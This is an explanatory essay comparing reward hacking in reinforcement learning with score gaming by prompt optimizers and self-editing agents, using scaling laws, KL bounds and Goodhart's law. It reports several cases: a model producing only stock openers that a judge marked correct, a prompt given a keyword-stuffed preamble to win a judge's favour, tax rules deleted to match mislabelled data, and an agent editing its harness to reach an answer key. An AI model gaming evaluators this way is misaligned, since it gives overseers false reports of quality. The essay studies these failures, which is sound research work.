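# Optimization pressure in prompt search compared with reward hacking in reinforcement learning

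## How prompts and weights are optimized, and how scores get gamed

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives when it is used. Developers can improve its performance on a task by adjusting the weights through reinforcement learning, or by keeping the weights fixed and searching for better instructions, which is called prompt optimization. Both methods try to raise a score, which usually comes from an inexpensive automatic check, such as a suite of tests or a second language model acting as a judge. Optimization pressure loosely means how hard a method pushes to raise that score. Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when a method raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without improving the work itself.

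Scores get gamed in both prompt search and reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria, and a cheap judge model (GPT-4o-mini) marked which criteria an answer met. To check whether the answers were improving, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models grade them on the same rubrics. The training judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. Often the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model improved until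 step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

The other case involves no training. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic prompt optimizers in production, mostly for reviewing contracts and compliance clauses. One of the judges compared the system's written reason for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's reason. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every reason began with a stock preamble full of the words this judge weighted most heavily. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Wahi's test suites were small, between 9 and 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. But rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a jump this large.

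The trained model eventually got worse on an outside benchmark, while the rewritten prompt gained nothing. Because the two cases differ in the task, the judge and the length of the run, these results don't show that training does more damage. A fair comparison requires a closer look at how each method uses a score.

### Training the weights

The basic unit of reinforcement learning on a language model is the rollout, which is one attempt at a task followed by scoring. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model answers prompts from a training set, a reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly in response, often over thousands of batches or more.

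Mahmoud and colleagues used a common version called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *ScRPO* (2025), a method that builds on it, sets out the procedure, the current model first writes a group of answers to the same question. The evaluator scores each of them. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average, and the update makes above-average answers likelier and below-average answers less likely. The comparison has a simple formula:

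advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers to a medical question score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best answer then gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst gets about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. To prevent abrupt changes to the weights, training limits the size of each update and usually penalizes KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from their starting point).

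Only score differences within a group affect training, so if a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error. If it overrates only some answers, such as long ones, the model learns to write longer answers. An exploit, meaning a specific behaviour that the evaluator scores too highly, has to appear in some rollout before training can favour it. Each update then makes it more common, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often.

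*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of reward hacking. During one training run, the model stopped solving problems and produced only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", so its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answers, kept marking these openers as right.

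### Rewriting the prompt

A prompt optimizer is a program that repeatedly proposes, tests and keeps new versions of a model's instructions. The best-known recent example is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Its candidate pool, the set of prompt versions kept so far, starts with only the developer's original prompt. GEPA splits the available examples into a feedback set and a validation set.

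GEPA starts each round by choosing a parent prompt. It finds the candidates with the top score on each validation case, discards any that another candidate matches or beats on every case, and picks one of the rest at random, with better odds for prompts that lead on more cases. In the GEPA paper's tests, a search that always picked the best overall prompt stalled early.

GEPA then runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set. It records what the model did, the scores, and any written feedback the evaluator can supply, such as a compiler's error message or the rubric criteria that an answer failed. It passes all of this to the proposer, the language model that writes the next candidate. The proposer identifies which instructions seem to have caused the failures and rewrites the prompt. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it if the average score has not improved.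 Otherwise, GEPA adds it to the pool and evaluates it on the whole validation set. When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The edits can be large. For one step of a system that answers questions by searching documents twice, the original prompt was a single sentence asking for a search query. The optimized prompt is about a page long, with worked examples and instructions that the second search should target what the first one missed and not paraphrase the original question.

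In the main experiments with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 rollouts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, where scores are used only to choose between candidates, so its proposer learns from rather few attempts. It gets more out of each one, though, because it can read why the evaluator took points off, whereas GRPO receives only a number per answer. These comments help when the evaluator is right, but they may also describe the evaluator's quirks.

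### Agents that edit themselves

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many engineers call this scaffold the harness. A self-editing agent rewrites parts of its own harness in response to feedback on its work and commits the changes, which then affect everything it does. Ren and colleagues consider such changes faster and easier to reverse than weight updates.

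Optimizing a shared prompt differs from revising an answer within a conversation because the prompt persists. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical companion to the field report, Wahi (2026) points out that a misleading explanation produced during one round of revision may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of later ones. But anyone can read a saved prompt, compare it with an earlier version and restore the old one. Weights can also be compared and restored, but nobody can read them.

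How an agent can game its score also depends on what it can edit. An agent that can change only its instructions has to game the score through what it writes, but one that can change its tools or code may be able to gain access to the scoring itself. Wahi gives the example of an edit that grants access to a file system that happens to contain an answer key. The edit is short, but its main effect is to alter the environment, so an edit's length doesn't indicate how large its consequences will be.

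### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

An optimizer raises a proxy score, which is meant to represent true quality. Researchers can only estimate true quality, usually with hidden tests, stronger judges or human review. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every common source of reward leaves something out. A reward model trained on human preferences reduces many considerations to one number. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into its scores. Unit tests and answer checkers seem more reliable, but they check only the result, not how the model reached it.

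Reward hacking, broadly defined, means raising the proxy score by exploiting its flaws rather than by doing the task better. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition, which also requires true quality to fall. The stock preamble in Wahi's field report would hardly count under the narrower definition, because the system still found defects as precisely as before. The broad definition is more useful for comparing methods, as long as one also records how severe each case is.

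The standard terms for this are weak and strong Goodhart effects. The effect is weak when the proxy score rises more than true quality does, and strong when true quality falls as the proxy score rises. The name comes from Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) introduced the distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, but defined the weak case slightly more narrowly, as one in which further optimization does nothing for the goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy, then keep only the options with the highest M and examine what happens to G as the selection gets stricter.

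The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If ξ follows a normal distribution, M remains a useful guide for a long time, and its correlation with G among the top options fades extremely slowly. If G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ follows an exponential distribution, G rises and then levels off while M keeps rising. If ξ has a heavier tail than G, the correlation can turn negative, because the highest-scoring options are the ones M overrates most. These results mostly assume that the errors are independent of G, which may not be true of a real judge. Still, they show why optimization pressure alone doesn't determine how severe gaming will be, since the same degree of selection can be harmless with one evaluator and damaging with another.

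Both effects appeared in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where scores first rose faster than quality and performance on HealthBench then declined. Such a decline is hard to attribute to a generous judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also tracks a training judge against a stronger one, notes that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's curve up or down. It cannot make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

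Prompt edits can also produce the strong effect. In Wahi's field report, a data bug had marked some contracts without mandatory tax clauses as compliant, so the system lost points when it correctly flagged the missing clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at its task. The bug led the optimizer to this error, whereas the stock preamble exploited a weakness that nothing in the edit history had indicated.

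Goodhart's law also has several mechanisms behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind, and it is unavoidable, because selecting on an imperfect score also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are seldom the best players.

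Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge whose readings are too low when the wind exceeds its design limits, as it does in the most damaging storms.

Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the world breaks the link between proxy and goal. A model of wind speeds may identify a good site for a windmill, but building many windmills there changes the wind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example closer to language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

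Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, in a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

The extremal and adversarial variants matter most for prompt search. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal failures may be invisible under weak optimization and appear with little warning once optimization is strong. If prompt search is weak optimization, an absence of observed failures could mean that it is safe, or only that nobody has yet optimized hard enough to reveal them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see the adversarial variant in their experiments, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. A present-day proposer that reads a judge's comments and plans its next edit is much closer to having that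 ability.

### Overfitting is a different problem

Much of the dispute about prompt search comes from confusing overfitting with exploiting a flawed evaluator. Overfitting means fitting the particular cases used for scoring, so the gains vanish on new cases scored the same way. Gains from exploiting a flawed evaluator survive on new cases, because the evaluator makes the same mistake there.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

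judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Exploitation raises the score through the bias term, the judge's systematic tendency to give higher scores for things like length or self-praise. Overfitting raises it through noise, if noise is defined broadly enough to include chance in which cases ended up in the scoring set.

Wahi's field report contains examples of both overfitting and exploiting a judge's bias. The team tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories, where it matched the reference scores exactly 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9% of the time, which exposed the overfitting. The report also uses the word "overfitting" for the stock preamble, but that problem came from the judge's preference for certain words, which new contracts would presumably have triggered too. Wahi's theoretical paper distinguishes the two problems. New inputs graded by the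 same biased judge can reveal memorized cases but still miss a shortcut that works on all of them, so detecting the shortcut requires a different evaluator.

Agrawal and colleagues found that scores for prompts evolved by GEPA dropped less from validation to test questions than earlier work on prompt optimization would have suggested. This is good evidence against overfitting, but it is not evidence about flaws in the metric, because the test questions were scored with the same metric.

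### The question and three answers

Text-level search uses few iterations and small candidate pools, and it is an open question whether it can game a flawed score as severely as reinforcement learning does. One answer is that prompt search is too weak, because a short search over instructions for a fixed model stays close to the model's ordinary behaviour and seldom reaches the evaluator's worst errors. Another is that a few text edits are enough, since a capable proposer can infer from feedback what the evaluator rewards and write the exploit into a single instruction. Wahi argues in a theoretical paper that neither method is more dangerous in general, and that the outcome depends on whether a particular search can reach and find the behaviours that the evaluator scores wrongly.

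## How optimization pressure is measured in each method

Optimization pressure can be measured in rollouts, update steps, candidates, bits or KL divergence, and which method appears to apply more pressure depends on the unit. In the GEPA comparison, each reinforcement learning run used 24,000 rollouts, while a prompt search may end up choosing among 20 prompts. Prompt search looks weak by these counts, but other units can give a different ranking.

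### Rollouts, update steps and candidates

Rollouts are easy to count and are a fairly good measure of the resources a method uses. They are a poor measure of pressure because methods differ so much in how much they improve the score per rollout. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score on six tasks by 9.6 points and GRPO by 3.7, although GRPO used far more rollouts. (GRPO did better on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems.) The contrast is sharper when counting only the rollouts that GEPA's proposer learned from. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed between 79 and 737 of these to reach its best performance, and on one task it matched GRPO's best validation score after six. Nothing suggests that these gains came from gaming the score, but the same procedure would also raise a flawed score.

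Update steps have a similar problem because they vary in size. In a prompt search, a step can replace one word or add a page. In training, the same amount of data can also affect models differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied models of three sizes trained to summarize Reddit posts. The training used three direct alignment methods, which adjust the weights from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat a human-written one. When the limit on KL was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, but the largest model showed little or no decline with one of the methods.

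Best-of-n samples n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so n is the natural measure of its optimization pressure. But n does not capture how much the candidates differ. Twenty near-copies of one prompt offer much less choice than twenty prompts with different strategies, and a proposer that keeps revising the same parent prompt may well produce near-copies.

### Bits of selection and bits of feedback

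A more general unit comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome achieved, and takes a logarithm:

optimization power in bits = log2(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top 5% represents 4.3 bits of optimization pressure. The best of 20 random draws lands roughly there. A one-in-a-million outcome represents about 20 bits.

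This definition measures the result, regardless of how the optimizer reached it. One reader objected in the comments that it ignores the number of trials. Another distinguished power, which is seen in outcomes, from effort or pressure, which is closer to the number of rounds multiplied by the resources each round uses. The distinction is useful here because a prompt search could involve little effort and still produce a very improbable result.

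The number of bits also depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the optimizer did nothing or took some default action. A prompt has no obvious default. If the default is the pool of 20 candidates, picking the best one takes 4.3 bits. If the default is every possible string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, picking one instruction takes about 344 bits. Neither number measures how the instruction affects the model's outputs.

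Bits can also measure how much an optimizer learns from its evaluator. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that common reinforcement learning methods take in about one bit per rollout, because each rollout contributes a single number to the update. One of the study's runs covered about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so it needed to absorb only about 320,000 bits. The same estimate for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero is 5.3 million bits.

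Written feedback can carry far more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text could carry up to about 17,600. If GEPA's proposer read that much text about each of its 79 to 737 training rollouts, it could receive at most 1.4 to 13 million bits. Scoring 24,000 rollouts from 1 to 10 would provide at most about 80,000 bits. By this count, the method with fewer rollouts could receive more information.

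I wouldn't be right to read much into these ceilings, though, since most of a typical comment is predictable or irrelevant.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) counts only the information that helps a learner rule out hypotheses. In its example, someone guesses how a coin behaves. Being told "match" or "miss" gives one bit, while being told that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails gives more.

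A few bits of information can also have large effects. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning works even though a rollout of perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens ends in one number, often just pass or fail. Some people infer that such training can only bring out behaviours the model already has. If so, the number of bits received is a poor predictor of how far the behaviour will move, because picking one existing behaviour over another takes very few bits.

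### KL divergence and the best-of-n bound

KL divergence ignores the search process and compares the outputs before and after optimization. One samples outputs from the optimized system, calculates how much likelier each has become than it was at the start, and averages the logarithm of that ratio:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability)

KL divergence is zero if optimization has not changed the system's output distribution. It is 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, if every output the system now produces is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was before optimization.

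For best-of-n there is a simple limit on this distance:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The limit can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n results gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. The limit is about 2.0 nats for n = 20 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, so taking 50 times as many samples raises it by less than 4 nats.

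This formula gives an upper bound on the KL, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved. Researchers had long treated it as exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the good one almost every time. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat one, which is usually the case for long answers but not for multiple-choice ones.

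The bound also assumes that the system always picks the top-scoring sample. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for a softer version that picks one of the n samples at random, favoring higher scores. If a sample with the highest possible score is only e times as likely to be picked as one with the lowest, the bound for 20 samples falls from 2.0 nats to about 0.9.

### The founding experiment

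*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the standard experiment on how true quality changes with KL. Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

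In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of KL, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly it is later reduced. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before quality declined.

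The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold score well. But results for individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge". The top answer among 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a far lower gold score. By n = 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than that of the sponge answer.

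### Why KL is not a common currency

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous one produced. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and much of that increase doesn't improve the score.

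Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. KL can overstate optimization because it includes changes in the outputs that don't affect the score. Suppose a prompt makes every answer open with a fixed sentence that the model would otherwise have produced with probability e^−30. That alone adds 30 nats, even if the evaluator ignores the sentence. KL can also be small when the change is harmful. If an exploit already appears in 5% of outputs, raising it to 50% takes as little as 0.8 nats.

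The reward gained for a given amount of KL varies even within reinforcement learning. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that with a stronger KL penalty, training reached the same reward at a lower KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton similarly found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but it did not measurably improve the gold score. A run that gains more reward for the same KL may therefore only be better at raising the proxy score.

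KL is still a useful scale within a single method. Rafailov and colleagues found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fitted their direct alignment runs, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more firmly than they support a particular formula.

The proxy score itself may be a better measure for comparing methods. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold score against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores early on but later reached a higher gold score. Researchers could apply the same approach to prompt search by optimizing prompts and weights against the same evaluator and comparing true quality at equal proxy scores. They could not compare the methods at proxy scores that only one of them reaches.

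### How much optimization an evaluator can support

The 2022 curves treat the proxy as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the result depends on the data behind it. They find that the achievable gain in true quality scales roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and each comparison records which of two answers an annotator preferred. K is the KL budget, the furthest the optimized system may move from the original.

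The reasoning treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. If the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, for a gain of about √(2K). But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give the optimizer no information about any others, so the data also limit the gain to about √(2 ln 2M). The smaller of these two limits determines the gain. (The full version replaces M with pM, where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.) Once K passes log M, increasing K further adds no true quality and risks overoptimization.

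In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores and much smaller models served as proxies. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of the same samples that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Neither method updated weights or searched over prompts.

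Under this result, pressure has to be judged relative to the evaluator. Ignoring constants, 600 comparisons support about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6, so 500 times as much data slightly less than doubles the budget. Best-of-20, at 2 nats, is well within both limits. The rule is harder to apply when a developer asks a general-purpose model to act as a judge, because there is no clear number of comparisons to count.

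### What one instruction can do

The same bound that applies to choosing among 20 outputs also applies when a proposer writes 20 prompts independently and the search keeps the best, but it limits only the distance from what the proposer would have written anyway. The chosen prompt can still move the model's outputs far from those under the original prompt, so choosing among 20 prompts is not necessarily as mild as choosing among 20 outputs.

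Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one answer per million, and a new instruction makes it appear in 90% of answers. Counting only whether the behaviour occurs, the KL is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.000001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.999999) ≈ 12.1 nats

The full KL cannot be lower, because any other change in the outputs adds to it. For best-of-n to match this, there must be a 90% chance that at least one of the n samples shows the behaviour. That takes about 2.3 million samples, even if the evaluator always ranks the behaviour first.

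| Samples (n) | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Chance of returning the one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% |
| 2.3 million | 13.6 | 90% |

Best-of-n also has to draw those samples again for every question, while prompt search has to find the instruction only once. By the rough rule above, 12 nats is close to the limit for a proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons.

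Wahi points out that limiting a prompt's length leaves finitely many possible prompts but gives no useful limit on KL, since a short edit can have large effects. Limiting KL directly would be more informative, although even then the available result gives only an upper bound on proxy error, and only under certain conditions.

The one-in-a-million figure is hypothetical, but a search by Agrawal and colleagues shows that a small edit can have a large effect. They reversed GEPA's objective to find prompts that lowered a model's score without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt was an ordinary instruction with a few pieces of trivia added, such as that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of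 an answer. The drop in accuracy alone implies a KL divergence of only about 1 nat. The full KL was probably larger, since the model presumably almost never wrote the placeholder before.

### Selection pressure and directed proposal

Pool size does not measure how the candidates were produced. Selection pressure is how strictly the score determines which candidates survive. In directed proposal, the proposer uses feedback to decide what to write next. Best-of-n has only selection, because the model writes all n outputs without seeing their scores. In reinforcement learning, each update also improves the model that generates later samples, but ordinarily without any explanation of the scores. GEPA combines selection with directed proposal.

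The direction feedback gives the proposer can matter far more than the number of candidate prompts in the pool. Suppose a proposer without feedback writes a particular exploit into one prompt in a million. A pool of 20 then has about a 0.002% chance of containing it. If the judge's comments reveal what it overrates, and the proposer then writes the exploit into one prompt in five, the chance rises to about 99% with the same pool size and selection rule. Feedback can also direct the proposer toward real improvements, so a strong proposer does not necessarily game the judge more. What it writes depends on what the comments reveal and on whether the exploit is easier to find than a better way of doing the task.

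Experiments can separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of what the proposer reads by changing one and holding the other fixed. Agrawal and colleagues kept GEPA's proposer and varied only the rule for choosing which prompt to revise. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, always revising the best prompt so far raised the average score by 6.1 points, and revising from the top four raised it by 5.1. GEPA's own rule, which also keeps prompts that lead on only a few cases, raised it by 12.4, so the strictest rule produced only about half the gain of GEPA's. A second experiment would keep the selection rule and vary what the proposer reads, for example by giving it only scores in one run and the judge's full comments in another.

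## The view that prompt search is too weak for severe gaming

A prompt search usually chooses among a few dozen candidates at most, for a model whose weights never change. This gives some reason to think the search cannot game a score severely. The strongest case for this view draws on several authors. Most were studying overfitting, personalization or persuasion, not reward hacking, and none argues for the whole conclusion.

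Together, their results suggest that a small search gains much of its score by luck, that a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, and that a prompt can store little memorized information, which may not help. Reinforcement learning can override written rules, and it outperforms prompt search in tests that give both the same budget.

### Luck in small searches

When a search scores several prompts on the same tasks and keeps the best one, the winner's score is usually too high, because the winner is partly whichever prompt got lucky. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each passing 60% of tasks in the long run, and a search tests each of them on 100 tasks. The standard error of one prompt's measured pass rate is

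√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt therefore scores about 69%, 9 points above its true rate of 60%, even though it is no better than the others. With 16 tasks, the gap is 23 points.

The errors are not independent, because variants of one prompt tend to pass and fail the same tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) divides the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each, and only the specific part produces false winners. If the results of any two of the 20 prompts differ on 20% of tasks, rather than the 48% that independence implies, the amount luck adds to the winner's score falls from 9 points to about 6.

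Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round, and keeping the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction. With 16 tasks for selection, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points higher. GEPA's validation scores were also too optimistic. With 16 validation questions, the validation gain at sorting questions by type was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. For customer requests to a bank, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

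Luck of this kind is regressional Goodhart, and it involves no exploit. In one set of runs on the banking requests, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimization runs, and in some conditions none of three attempts improved on the original prompt. MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions, lowered accuracy more often than not.

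But luck can outweigh only small effects, and a severe exploit usually has a large one. Suppose one of the 20 prompts contains an exploit that adds 5 points. On 100 tasks, the search would pick that prompt only about 23% of the time. If the exploit added 30 points, the search would pick it almost every time. The stock preamble in Wahi's field report raised the pass rate by 57 points. Adding tasks reduces the effect of luck, but it also makes small exploits easier to select. With 2,500 tasks, the search would nearly always pick the 5-point exploit too.

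Hu and Tang's tasks also had fixed correct answers, which left little for a prompt to exploit. Their runs are good evidence of how much a search gains from luck, but they can't show what the same search would do if the judge had a systematic flaw.

### What a fixed model can do

A prompt optimizer can only elicit behaviour that the model already has the ability and tendency to produce. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) formalizes this limit by treating a fixed model as a mixture of behaviours learned in training. Adding text to the context changes the probabilities of these behaviours but not the behaviours themselves, so every prompt produces a mixture of the same behaviours. If the best way of doing a task lies outside all these mixtures, no prompt can produce it. Code in the harness may be able to, because it can compute a value or change an action after the model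 has proposed it.

Gan and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on simulated everyday tasks, such as sending messages and payments, that came with rules about a user's preferences. Stating a rule in the prompt was enough when the agent only had to follow a format. For example, the agent always signed text messages with the user's first name when the prompt included that rule, and never did otherwise. Rules that required calculation or a record of past events were harder. Even with the rule in the prompt, the agent failed to use the customer's habitual payment card 78% of the time and got a character-count checksum wrong half the time. When code in the harness handled the calculation and record-keeping, those failure rates fell to zero and 17%, respectively.

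Games show a similar limit. In Zhou (2026), *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a fixed DeepSeek model repeatedly rewrote its own harness. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult games but not on NetHack, which is much harder. Zhou attributes the NetHack result to the model's limits, although the game also gave the model little useful feedback.

There is also a limit on how many instructions a search can learn reliably. In Gan and colleagues' model, a user has d yes-or-no preferences, the prompt holds L statements about them, and the learner receives n pieces of feedback. Each piece is correct with probability ½ + γ. When L is no larger than d, the expected excess error is at most

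(d − L)/d + L·exp(−2γ²·n/L)

with n/L rounded down. The first term covers preferences that the prompt leaves out, and it is zero once L reaches d. The second covers statements that the learner got wrong. With 8 preferences and 80 pieces of feedback that are 90% reliable, the bound is 0.51 for 4 statements, 0.33 for 8 and 0.77 for 10. Longer prompts eventually do worse because the same evidence has to support more statements.

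The experiments showed the same pattern. The agent violated 77% of applicable preferences with no stored statements, 20% with 10, and about 25% to 27% with 20 or more. Agents that updated their own memory or checks also stopped improving. After 24 rounds of feedback, the two best methods still had a violation rate of about 48%, compared with 7% for a prompt that stated every preference correctly. Some of this gap is probably because the feedback withheld details of two of the five preferences.

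More general results also suggest that prompts have limited reach. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prompts of reasonable length cannot steer any fixed transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) to every possible set of answers. If a model fails at a long task without a prompt, a prompt much shorter than the task is very unlikely to help. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. However, *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a suitable prompt can make one specially constructed transformer compute anything that a computer can.

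These limits on prompt search matter less for gaming than for doing a task well, because many exploits are easy. Any capable model can write a stock preamble, pad an answer or claim to have checked its work. The reachability theorem rules out behaviours the model cannot produce, but not rare ones, which a prompt can make common just by changing the mixture.

The capacity result gives even less protection against a simple exploit. For a single statement and 20 pieces of feedback that are each 90% reliable, the second term of the bound is exp(−6.4), or about 0.002. A search too small to learn ten subtle preferences could therefore easily learn that the judge gives higher scores to one phrase.

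Yu and colleagues also found that when a prompt is much longer than its task, the model tends to copy one answer from the prompt and give it to every question with the same length and final token. That would ruin performance on most tasks, but it could still work as an exploit. In Zhao and colleagues' training run, for example, the judge accepted stock openers in place of solutions.

Prompt search is limited more by what a model is willing to do than by what it is able to do. A model may refuse an instruction to invent evidence, but it has little reason to refuse one about how to begin a paragraph. The argument that prompt search is too weak for severe gaming is therefore most convincing for exploits that the model would recognize as wrong, and for optimizers that can edit only text. Gan and colleagues' theorem does not apply in the same way to an agent that can also rewrite its control code.

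### How much a prompt can memorize

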